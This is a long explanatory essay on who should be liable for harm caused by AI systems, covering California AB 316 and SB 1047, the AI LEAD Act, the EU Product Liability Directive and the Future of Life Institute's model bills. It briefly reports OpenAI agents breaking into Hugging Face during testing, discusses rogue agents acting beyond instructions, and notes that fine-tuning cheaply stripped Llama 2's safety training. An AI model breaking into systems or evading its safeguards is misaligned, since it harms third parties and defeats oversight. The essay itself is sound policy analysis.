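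California has ruled out arguments like Air Canada's by statute. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, as the law firm Baker Botts notes, and it applies equally to developers, deployers and users. It doesn't by itself make any of them liable, because the victim still has to prove a case. Defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault, so a deployer can still blame the company that trained the model.

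The foreseeability exception could be large. A deployer might accept full responsibility for its software in principle, then argue that no reasonable business could have foreseen what the software did. AB 316 allows this argument, even though it is close to the defence the law bans.

### What a deployer cannot fix

A business that rents a model can test its answers but usually cannot examine the training data or alter the weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) makes this the main objection to leaving liability with deployers. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, says that frontier developers alone control a model's design, training data, testing and safety mechanisms. It also says that they routinely use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies with little ability to test or repair the model. (Open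 weights weaken the first point, since anyone can retrain an open model, but a small business rarely has the expertise.)

The objection is strongest when the same flaw affects many deployers. Suppose 1,000 businesses rent the same model, and each could guard against a flaw in it by buying a $500 filter, for a total of $500,000. If the developer could remove the flaw for $50,000, buying the filters would be wasteful. But no single deployer will pay the developer $50,000 to save itself $500, and getting a thousand of them to split the bill would be difficult. If only the deployers were liable, each would probably buy its own filter.

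Even where the law makes the developer liable, a contract that requires the deployer to indemnify the developer can leave the deployer paying for the developer's bad design. The deployer might demand a lower price in exchange, which would shift the cost back to the developer if the deployer can estimate the risk it is taking on. A shop that has never seen the developer's test results can't estimate that risk, and it may not have the bargaining power to get a lower price.

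There is a good argument for making deployers liable for the setting in which a model is used and developers liable for the model itself. But it is hard to write a law that separates the two, especially when the deployer has changed the model.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), now before the U.S. Senate, is one attempt to share liability along the chain. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. Under Section 101, a victim can win against a developer by proving that it designed the system carelessly, gave inadequate warnings or broke an express promise about the product. The developer is also strictly liable if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when distributed. In a design case, the victim normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

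Section 102 makes a deployer liable as if it were the developer in two situations. The first is when the deployer intentionally misuses the system, contrary to its intended purpose, and the misuse causes the harm. The second is when the deployer makes a "substantial modification", meaning a deliberate change that alters the system's purpose, function, design or use, and that the developer did not authorise and could not reasonably have anticipated. A change that only reduces risk does not count.

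A deployer that has done neither of these things is liable mainly as a backstop. Under section 302, the judge must release it from the case on request if the developer is a party, is within the court's jurisdiction and can pay. If the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, the court may hold the deployer liable for everything the developer would have owed. The deployer can then seek repayment from the developer, but is unlikely to recover much if the developer is bankrupt.

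This gives victims somebody to sue and gives deployers a reason to prefer suppliers that are solvent and easy to sue. It does less to make deployers careful. A clinic that licenses a ready-made chatbot for its intended purpose and never tests the answers has neither modified nor misused it, so it can be dismissed from the case. An ordinary negligence claim against the clinic under state law might still succeed, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

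The bill's definition of "deployer" also includes anyone who operates an AI system for personal use. Read literally, the backstop could reach somebody running a foreign open-weight model at home. To limit the problem, the bill requires foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States before offering a system there, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop those that do not. However, a court order would not affect weights that people had already downloaded.

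Two clauses on sharing the loss are unclear. When developer and deployer have both contributed, each is jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm" its own conduct caused. But liability for a portion is several liability, so a court would have to decide whether the drafters meant joint and several liability or only several liability. Section 201 voids contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, but it does not mention indemnities, which can have the same effect.

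The legislation tracker BillTrack50 shows no action on the bill since it was referred to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) reports complaints that the bill would stifle innovation and that its standards are too vague. The bill would also apply to harms that happened before it became law, which raises questions of fairness.

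### Europe's product rules and the missing directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which shares liability along the chain, is about to take effect. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, according to the text as corrected in May. Member states have until December 9 to pass the necessary national laws, and the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products.

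Software counts as a product under the directive's strict liability rules. The directive's preamble, as Lexaris reproduces it, includes software accessed through the cloud and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It also says that information is not a product, which leaves some doubt about whether the rules cover a chatbot that only gives bad advice.

Under the directive, a deployer becomes a manufacturer if it presents a product as its own under its name or trademark, or if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market. The manufacturer of a finished product is liable for defective components, including a model it bought from someone else, and so is the component's maker. The injured person can collect the whole loss from either, and no contract can take that right away. The companies can still agree by contract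 which of them finally bears the loss, and a small software company can even have its business customers waive their right to recover from it.

The directive also helps victims with evidence. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, or the causal link, once the victim has shown that it is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. Victims will need these rules more when the product is a neural network they cannot inspect than when it is a simple object such as a ladder.

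The exemption for free and open-source software applies only to software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Giving a product away does not make it non-commercial under the directive's definitions. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) adds that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. A hobbyist who publishes a model is probably exempt, but a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services may not be. A business that builds a hobbyist's model into its own product is still liable for that product.

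The directive leaves out large kinds of loss. It compensates people, not companies, for injury, recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, and it excludes property used only for professional purposes. A family has a claim if herbicide from the AI-controlled sprayer drifts onto their garden, but the owner of a commercial orchard has none if the herbicide kills the trees. The directive would not cover Moffatt's fare or the damage to the Munich publisher's reputation either.

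People with those losses must rely mainly on national law, under which they often have to prove fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the Commission's record in a parliamentary debate on October 22, 2026. He said that the Commission had supported the directive, but that national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the revised product rules address some of the same problems.

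Socialists and Greens want liability legislation back. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, points out that fines under the Act punish a company without compensating its victims. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies with the maker of an exploding phone charger, whom everyone expects to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, disagreed, arguing that Europe already has a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). She said that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones and that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the global rules.

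From December 9, the EU will treat defective software much like a defective phone charger, so the charger is not the best example for van Sparrentak's case. Her demand that a new law cover testing and development is harder to answer. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how incidents with agents in testing revived the argument over who should pay for harm that occurs before commercial release. A manufacturer can defeat a claim under the product directive by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. A model still in testing may have no outside deployer either, so a law aimed at deployers would not cover it.

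### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The institute's proposal, published in July 2026 for American states to adopt, covers only general-purpose models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and could cause death, serious injury or disruption to critical infrastructure. This excludes most AI products. The covered models would count as products under each state's existing law, and the developer would be their manufacturer unless a third party had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Courts would judge whether a model was defective partly by its human control mechanisms, its security and how rigorously it was tested before release. As in California, defendants could not use the defence that the AI had acted on its own.

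The bill is more direct than the AI LEAD Act about contracts between businesses and voids any that shift a frontier developer's liability to someone else. Its summary says, somewhat inconsistently, that only frontier developers are liable but also that distributors and deployers can be jointly and severally liable, with shares based on what each contributed to the harm. The most likely reading is that start-ups do not become manufacturers merely by using a frontier model but can still be liable for their own mistakes. The institute has also written a strict liability bill aimed more squarely at developers.

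Buterin's objection to thresholds based on training cost also applies to this one. The bill would not cover a dangerous model trained with slightly less computing power, and victims would have to rely on the uncertain state law that the bill was meant to clarify.

### A pool company and its open-weight model

Suppose a pool-maintenance company with four employees downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on its own service records and sells the result, under its own name, as an assistant that runs the chemical pumps at customers' homes. When a customer asks it to clear cloudy water, the assistant runs the acid and chlorine pumps together, and the toxic gas injures a neighbour. The original model would have refused to run both pumps at once, but the fine-tuning removed that safeguard. The developer had published the weights for anyone to adapt and knew that fine-tuning could have this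 effect.

| Design | Pool company | Model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence law with AB 316 | Liable if careless | Liable if careless |
| AI LEAD Act | Depends on whether the assistant counts as a new product | Liable for careless design, poor warnings or a dangerous defect |
| EU directive | Liable if the assistant is defective | Liable too if the model is defective and not exempt |
| Model bill | Liable for its contribution | Liable as manufacturer if the model is defective and above the threshold |

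The cheapest precaution was probably an interlock, a switch that stops the two pumps from running together whatever the software tells them to do. Only the pool company could have fitted one. Under California's negligence rules, the neighbour would ask why it hadn't, and the company could not defend itself by saying that the AI had acted on its own. In Europe, the neighbour would not need to prove carelessness, because the company sold the assistant as its own product and an assistant that exposes people next door to toxic gas is less safe than anyone is entitled to expect.

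Under the AI LEAD Act, the outcome depends on whether the court treats the assistant as a new product. If it does, the pool company is the developer and is liable for the missing interlock. The court could instead treat the assistant as the original model with some changes. The model's developer expected people to fine-tune it, so the change would not be a "substantial modification", and the company could leave the case as long as the developer can be sued and is able to pay. The only party that could have fitted the interlock might then owe nothing under the bill. But if the developer is abroad and beyond the court's reach, the four-person company could have to pay everything the developer would have owed.

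The developer's position in Europe depends first on whether it published the weights commercially. If it did, it could argue that the model became dangerous only after release, but the directive removes that defence for substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control. Control includes changes by others that the manufacturer authorises or consents to. A licence that invites everyone to fine-tune the model might count as consent, though no court has yet had to decide this.

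Buterin would reduce a developer's liability once it gives up control of its model. The AI LEAD Act, the EU directive and the institute's bill conflict with this, because each makes it harder to shift liability to the person who modified a model if the developer foresaw the modification. Publishing weights makes almost any modification foreseeable. The developer in this example could have warned the pool company that fine-tuning weakens safeguards. That would help it against a claim that it gave no warning, but would also show that it had expected the fine-tuning.

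## The case for making developers liable

People who want developers to be liable start from the fact that developers know more than their customers about a model's faults. A pool company that sends a model a hundred requests a day would wait about 27 years, on average, to encounter a fault that appears once in a million requests. A developer whose model answers a hundred million requests a day would encounter it about a hundred times daily. The developer can also look for such faults before release, with money and tools that few customers have. Supporters of developer liability can grant Buterin's point that nobody who trains a general-purpose model knows what a particular user will do with it, because the developer still knows better than anyone how often the model goes wrong and in what ways.

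The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit best known for criticising social media, argues in *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* that liability should fall mainly on developers because this costs society least. Developers understand their systems best and have power over the businesses that buy those systems, but they share too little about the risks, so customers bear the cost of dangers they could not judge.

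The centre offers no figures. Its argument is strongest for faults present in every copy of a model, and weak for mistakes specific to one business, such as a car dealer's chatbot agreeing to absurd prices. Deployers would still have some duties under the centre's approach. Those that materially change a model would take on a developer's responsibilities, and the rest, except small businesses, would have to manage and disclose risks.

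The framework covers "inherently dangerous" AI, meaning the most capable models and any system that people use for sensitive purposes such as hiring, medical devices or running a power grid. It treats the developer as a manufacturer, liable for an unreasonably unsafe design or inadequate warnings. As in Hand's formula, a court would weigh the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the burden of a safer design, including any loss of usefulness. A developer that should have discovered a danger after release would have to issue an update or a recall, or tell deployers how to avoid the harm.

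In return, a developer that tests thoroughly, discloses vulnerabilities and publishes an "AI Data Sheet", modelled on the safety sheets for hazardous chemicals, is presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. This partly brings back the problem that advocates of developer liability complain about most, that the developer holds the evidence of carelessness, though the data sheet would at least give a victim's lawyer some information to start from.

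### When reasonable care is not enough

Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, doubts that any rule based on reasonable care is enough for the most powerful models. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argued for treating the training and deployment of such models as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable, as blasting companies are. Nobody yet knows how to make an advanced model reliably do what its developer wants, so even a careful developer exposes strangers to a serious risk, and negligence law leaves the cost of that risk with the strangers. (Weil would add punitive damages for risks too large to insure.)

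Strict liability also gives developers a reason to invent new safeguards. Suppose a developer already uses every standard safeguard, and its model still carries $100 million of expected harm. A $10 million research project has a one in four chance of finding a method that would halve this harm at no further cost. On average the project would prevent $12.5 million of harm, so it is worth doing. Under negligence the developer already owes nothing, so the project would not reduce its liability, and success might even raise the standard that courts hold it to. Under strict liability the project would save the developer $2.5 million on average, net of the research cost.

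Weil (2026) extends the argument to AI agents in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*. He thinks the law still doesn't hold companies adequately responsible for agents' conduct. Other lawyers at least share his doubts about current law. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger that agents pose to third parties.

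Another argument for developer liability is fairness. The developer decides when to release a model and collects the revenue, so it should pay when a risk it profited from injures someone. Developers are also usually among the richest companies in the chain, so a victim is more likely to receive compensation. That is a good reason to choose them if the aim is compensation, but a company's wealth does not show that it could have prevented the accident. Ball made this complaint about suits against carmakers.

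Critics usually object that strict liability would hold back innovation. In a commentary on the California bill SB 1047, the Institute for Law & AI answers that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. By this reasoning, if a model does more good than harm, its developer can pay for the harm and still make a profit.

But a developer rarely captures all the value its model creates. Suppose a model would produce $10 billion in benefits, of which the developer would keep $2 billion as profit, and $3 billion in expected harm. Releasing it would leave society $7 billion better off, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion, so it wouldn't release the model. A developer that charges for its model could raise prices to cover the loss, but one that gives its weights away could not. Negligence law would let a careful developer release the model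 without paying for the harm, but victims would then bear the $3 billion.

### What courts do now

American judges could adopt Weil's rule without new legislation. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. They include whether reasonable care can remove the risk, how common the activity is and how valuable it is to the community.

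The last factor is a serious obstacle. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, victims would have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the industry is still working out what reasonable practice is. Calo still expects negligence suits to push companies towards better testing and controls, as they have in computer security.

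Proving carelessness may also be easier than advocates of strict liability suggest. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that courts do not always need to examine how an AI system works internally. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone. But this inference depends on the accident looking like a malfunction. A model that gives accurate chemistry lessons to someone secretly planning a poisoning has not obviously malfunctioned, so to prove carelessness the victim would need to know what the developer tested for and what it decided to ignore.

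Lawsuits over suicides have tested developers' liability most directly so far. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, alleging that it had contributed to her teenage son's death. A federal court in Florida allowed her product liability claim to proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The court treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions within it. A family could therefore sue over a missing age check, for example, but would find it harder to sue over an opinion a character voiced.

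The decision only allowed the case to continue. Character Technologies and Google, which the mother had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in a California court (*Raine v. OpenAI*), alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to their son's suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed the death at least partly on misuse of its product. By Axios' count, OpenAI now faces a dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to wrongful death, mental distress or a public nuisance.

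Making users liable would not help these families, because the user is the person who died. But the suits show little about how a court would divide liability between a developer and a separate deployer, since each company supplied both the model and the app. The spraying accident is a harder case, because the developer could blame a software company and a farm.

### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill for American states that would establish the strict rule courts may be unwilling to create. It was published in July alongside the institute's product liability bill. It declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity. The bill's findings cite the gravity of the risk and the impossibility of removing it through reasonable care, but they do not weigh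 AI's value to the community, which is the consideration behind Calo's prediction.

Under strict liability, victims would have to prove only that the model caused the harm, not that the developer was careless or the model defective. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defends this rule partly because the design, training and safety choices are known only inside a few laboratories. It also argues that the public cannot trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care, and that the risk remains high even with safeguards. Of the last two claims, only the one about remaining risk calls for strict liability, because negligence law already holds a company liable for failing to take care, if the victim can prove it.

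**Which harms count.** Strict liability would apply only to catastrophes, which the bill defines in four ways:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage over twelve months

The deaths and injuries can come from one event or build up over any twelve months, across all of one developer's models. A hundred unrelated deaths in a year could qualify, which might matter to a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. The infrastructure category has no minimum number of casualties or dollars, so it may be the easiest to meet. An agent that shut down a city's water supply for a day might qualify without injuring anyone.

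With thresholds of this kind, a little more damage can create a very large liability. If a developer's models destroy $990 million of property in a year, the owners have no claim under the bill. If the models destroy another $20 million before the year ends, the developer appears to owe the full $1.01 billion. When total damage is below the threshold, victims, including the neighbour injured by the pool company's toxic gas, still have their ordinary claims.

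**Which developers count.** The bill covers a company that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model and has carried out or directed a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. Each state could change that figure. The test applies to the company, although the institute's summary describes the covered models as having been trained with that much computation. A company that had done one such run would therefore be liable for its smaller models too, as long as they were general-purpose and capable of causing a catastrophe. A company that had never done a run that large would be exempt, however dangerous its model. Buterin sees this gap in any threshold based on training cost.

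All frontier developers that contributed to a harmful model would be jointly and severally liable, including a developer that published a model another large developer then fine-tuned. Courts would divide the loss among them according to how much each contributed to the harm.

Deployers, distributors, cloud providers, universities and end users owe nothing under the bill, unless they are under common control with a developer in the chain. They can still face ordinary negligence or product liability claims. A victim could sue a careless hospital, for example, but has little reason to if they can collect from a rich developer without proving fault. The bill gives that developer a right to recover only from other developers. Deployers therefore have less incentive to take care, even when their precautions would be worth the cost.

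The bill also stops developers from shifting their liability to customers. It voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a frontier developer for liability under the act. Read literally, this would also void a developer's liability insurance, because the insurer promises to defend and indemnify the developer. A court might well avoid that reading, but the drafters could remove the problem with one sentence.

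**Released weights.** A frontier developer that publishes weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any deployment of the model, or any model derived from it, within five years of release. It is unclear how this clause fits with the rest of the bill, which already makes developers liable for *all* catastrophic harm their models cause, whether or not it was foreseeable and without a five-year limit. If the clause replaces the general rule, open developers face less liability than closed ones. If it adds to the general rule, the five-year limit has no effect. The summary's heading, "Open-weight releases carry responsibility", suggests that the institute did not intend the clause as a concession to open developers.

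A single state could have a large effect by passing the bill. It applies if the victim lives in the state, the harm occurs there, or the model was available or accessible there, and nearly every commercial model meets the last condition. A victim in another country could perhaps sue, though the developer would surely challenge that reach in court.

### Two drafts in Congress

Representative Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would help third parties sue, would also clarify developers' liability when their AI agents cause harm, Wu reports. Trahan released it on October 7, 2026 as a discussion draft, a stage before formal introduction, according to Targeted News Service.

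The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is mainly a plan for regulation. The sponsors published an outline in November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on December 2. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous releases. It would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

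Whether the developer pays would depend largely on the word "unintended". If an agent breaks into a company's computers without being asked, the developer would presumably pay. If a criminal orders the break-in, the user intended it, and the developer might escape liability. The ARCH Act would make the developer pay even then if the damage were catastrophic, and the institute's own leading example is an AI that helps somebody develop a bioweapon.

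The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), emphasises civil penalties instead. Penalties can deter a company, but the money normally goes to the government, so the liability clause matters more to victims. Both drafts focus on third parties, which suggests that neither would do much for families like the Raines, whose son was the user.

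The White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but experts warn that American law may not cover rogue agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that the remaining gaps are especially large for model developers. If that is right, relying on lawsuits without changing the law would leave developers better protected than the policy implies.

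### Foreseeable misuse

Defenders of developers argue that a general-purpose model is like a hammer, whose maker is not liable when somebody uses it to break a window, and that a model has far more uses than anyone could foresee. A federal policy framework that The Fulcrum summarises likewise recommends that developers not be held responsible when a third party misuses their tools.

Product law does not excuse manufacturers merely because a customer did something they had not intended. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision drove the steering column into a driver's head. General Motors argued that it had no duty to design a car that was safe in a crash, because cars are not meant for collisions. A federal appeals court disagreed, reasoning that collisions are a foreseeable result of driving. It held that the company had to take reasonable care to protect people in them,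 although it did not have to build a car in which nobody could get hurt.

The same reasoning applies to misuse. People stand on chairs and drive too fast, and a manufacturer that can expect this must take reasonable steps to make it less dangerous. The Center for Humane Technology proposes writing this rule into law for AI, so that a developer's duty of care would cover people who misuse its product in foreseeable ways. This is a good answer to the toolmaker argument for the most common kinds of misuse. Developers test their models for help with hacking and biological weapons before release, so they can hardly claim that they didn't foresee such uses. OpenAI would also have trouble arguing that it couldn't foresee suicidal teenagers talking to ChatGPT.

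But to be negligent, a developer must have skipped a reasonable precaution as well as foreseen the harm. A model that finds security holes helps both the people who repair software and the people who attack it. The developer knows that some users will be attackers, but a court could decide that answering was reasonable if refusing every request to find security holes would leave many more defenders without help. a16z's complaint about broad fixes is strongest in cases like this.

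It is also unclear how specific the foresight has to be. The developer of the crop-planning model could foresee that it would sometimes get numbers wrong, but probably not that a plan would send herbicide over an orchard on a windy day. Courts generally ask whether the *kind* of harm was foreseeable, which helps the orchard's owner, but with a general-purpose model almost any kind of harm is foreseeable if it is described broadly enough. The centre concedes in a note that foreseeability may be difficult to prove when the technology changes quickly and its results are hard to predict, and suggests letting a federal agency define the term more clearly. That would help judges, but it would also bring back the technical rule-making that Buterin hoped liability could avoid.

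For closed models, the ARCH Act does not require that a harm be foreseeable. Its defenders therefore need a different reply to the toolmaker objection, which is that a company releasing something this dangerous should pay for unforeseeable harms too. This liability may lead the company to release fewer models or spend longer looking for dangers it has not thought of, though it will not produce a better safeguard against a harm that no one could have imagined.

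## The fight over California's SB 1047

In 2024 California nearly imposed a statutory duty of care on developers of the most powerful AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February. Both chambers had passed it by August 29, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill was much milder than the strict liability Weil and the Future of Life Institute want, because a developer that took reasonable care would have met its duty even if its model later caused a disaster. Much of the technology industry fought it anyway, partly because early drafts were much harsher on open-weight models than the final text.

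### What the bill required

Both chambers passed a version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that applied to "covered models". Until 2027, this meant models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million of computing power became the developer of a new covered model.

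The developer's duty concerned only "critical harms", which the bill defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried them out or gave precise instructions
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
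- other harms of comparable gravity

The bill left "mass casualties" undefined. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, so a developer would not have been responsible for harm from a model that repeated a public chemistry textbook.

The bill required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. They also had to write and publish a safety protocol, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Before training began, they had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training and every copy or derivative of the model under their control.

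The bill also included a know-your-customer rule for computing power. It required operators of large computing clusters to record the identity and payment details of any customer renting enough capacity to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down that customer's machines. For someone with Buterin's worries, this is a much smaller intrusion than identity checks on chatbot users, because very few customers rent that much computing power.

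Only the Attorney General could enforce the duties on developers. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model barely over the threshold, that is at most $10 million for a first violation. In the earlier example of a $50,000 safeguard against a $1 billion harm, a developer without the safeguard would face an expected penalty of only $10,000, too little to persuade a self-interested company to buy it.

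Most of the deterrence would therefore have had to come from damages, including punitive damages, which the Attorney General could seek in addition to penalties. The bill did not explain how a court should measure damages or whether victims would receive them. Penalties would have gone into a state law-enforcement fund.

### What negligence law already required

California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. In 2024, victims could already have sued a developer for carelessly releasing a model that shut down a hospital's power supply. SB 1047 did not give victims a new right to sue or change their existing claims.

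SB 1047 would mainly have added duties that applied before anyone was hurt. Under negligence law, a developer that skips its safety tests owes nothing if nobody suffers a loss. Under the bill, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order that developer to do the tests, and could have sought a penalty if the threat of harm was imminent.

When a criminal uses a model to attack strangers, a developer sued for negligence can argue that it owed the victims no duty, or that the crime was the real cause of their loss. Courts might take years to resolve that question. The bill would have made clear that the developer's duty extended to some crimes by other people, because it covered harms that a model "materially enabled". That rule applied directly only to cases brought by the Attorney General, but a victim suing for negligence could have cited a breach of the statute as evidence of carelessness,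 and the published protocols and audit summaries would have helped to prove it.

Courts judging reasonable care were to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. The comparison gave developers with weaker protocols than their peers a reason to improve them. It gave them less reason if the whole industry was careless, but the bill called all these factors "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could still have found a common practice unreasonable.

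SB 1047 barred developers from using contracts to shift their liability under the bill to customers in exchange for access to a model. It also required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly and severally liable, as far as the law allowed, if they had unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to limit liability and that structure would stop the state from collecting.

### How the amendments changed the position of open models

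The early drafts required developers to be able to shut down a model and all its copies and derivatives on computers in the custody or control of "a person", without making clear which person. If this meant anyone, no developer could have complied after publishing weights, because it could not shut down copies on other people's computers. In June 2024 the legislature limited the duty to computers the developer itself controlled, and the final text kept that limit. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described a duty to turn off models that companies "directly control".

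Limiting the shutdown rule to copies the developer controlled resolved the complaint that the rule amounted to a ban on open weights, but it exempted the copies that are hardest to control. The duty of care remained as wide as before. The final bill mentioned control in its provisions on shutdowns, cybersecurity and incident reports, but the duty to guard against unreasonable risks covered all derivatives, including those the developer did not control.

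Fine-tuning raised a similar problem, because the bill at first held the original developer responsible for derivatives however much somebody else had changed them. The June amendments moved responsibility to the fine-tuner if the extra training used at least a quarter of the computing power of the original training. Later amendments replaced that fraction with the fixed number of operations, and the August amendments added the $10 million test.

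The change protected a developer whose model another wealthy company had largely rebuilt. It did little about the modification that worried people most, removing a model's safeguards, because that is cheap. In 2023, researchers at Palisade Research removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Someone who did the same to a covered model would have been far below the threshold for becoming its developer.

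The final wording on cheap fine-tuning was also odd. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, so a $200 modification produced neither a derivative nor a new covered model. The drafters almost certainly didn't intend this. Even on the literal reading, the original developer could still have been liable, because it was responsible for harm that its own covered model materially enabled, and its safety protocol had to assess the risks of later modifications.

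### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to the Assembly offering to support the bill if legislators amended it. The company wanted the state to rely on deterrence and to cut back "pre-harm enforcement", meaning legal action against a developer before its model has hurt anyone. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best way to test or secure frontier models, so a state agency that prescribed safety measures in advance could easily prescribe the wrong ones. It wanted each developer to write its own safety plan and be held responsible if a catastrophe followed. The quality of the plan would help a court decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic still wanted the state to be able to act early against developers that had no plan, failed to follow their plan or lied about it, and against imminent catastrophic risks.

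The idea resembles Buterin's reason for preferring liability to technical rules. Its weakness is that deterrence comes too late for the first victims, and a company that expects to be bankrupt after a catastrophe has little to fear from a lawsuit. Anthropic's exceptions covered part of this problem, but they did not cover a company that faithfully followed a bad plan until the danger became imminent.

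In August legislators adopted much of this. They dropped a planned Frontier Model Division, limited penalties for developers to cases of actual harm or imminent threat, and told courts to consider the safety protocol. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", and removed the threat of perjury charges over statements to the state. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

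The revised bill still allowed the Attorney General to seek a court order before any harm occurred. It also kept the audits and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would approve regulations and include a seat for the open-source community. Companies that objected to any regulation of models themselves therefore had no reason to change their minds.

### The case against the bill and the case for it

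OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against SB 1047, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, and eight California members of Congress asked Newsom to veto it.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, was among those who thought the bill regulated the wrong thing. He saw safety as a property of applications. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its manufacturer cannot make it safe for every use. The comparison works well for ordinary AI accidents such as the one with the sprayer, but less well for a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, because the developer can either train the model to refuse or decide not to release it.

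Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected in *Fortune* that the bill would punish an original developer for misuse it could not have predicted. Other opponents complained that this responsibility had no end date. The bill indeed set no time limit, and it required developers to reassess their safeguards every year. That is manageable with a closed model, but a company that has published a model's weights can reassess its safeguards and still be unable to fix other people's copies.

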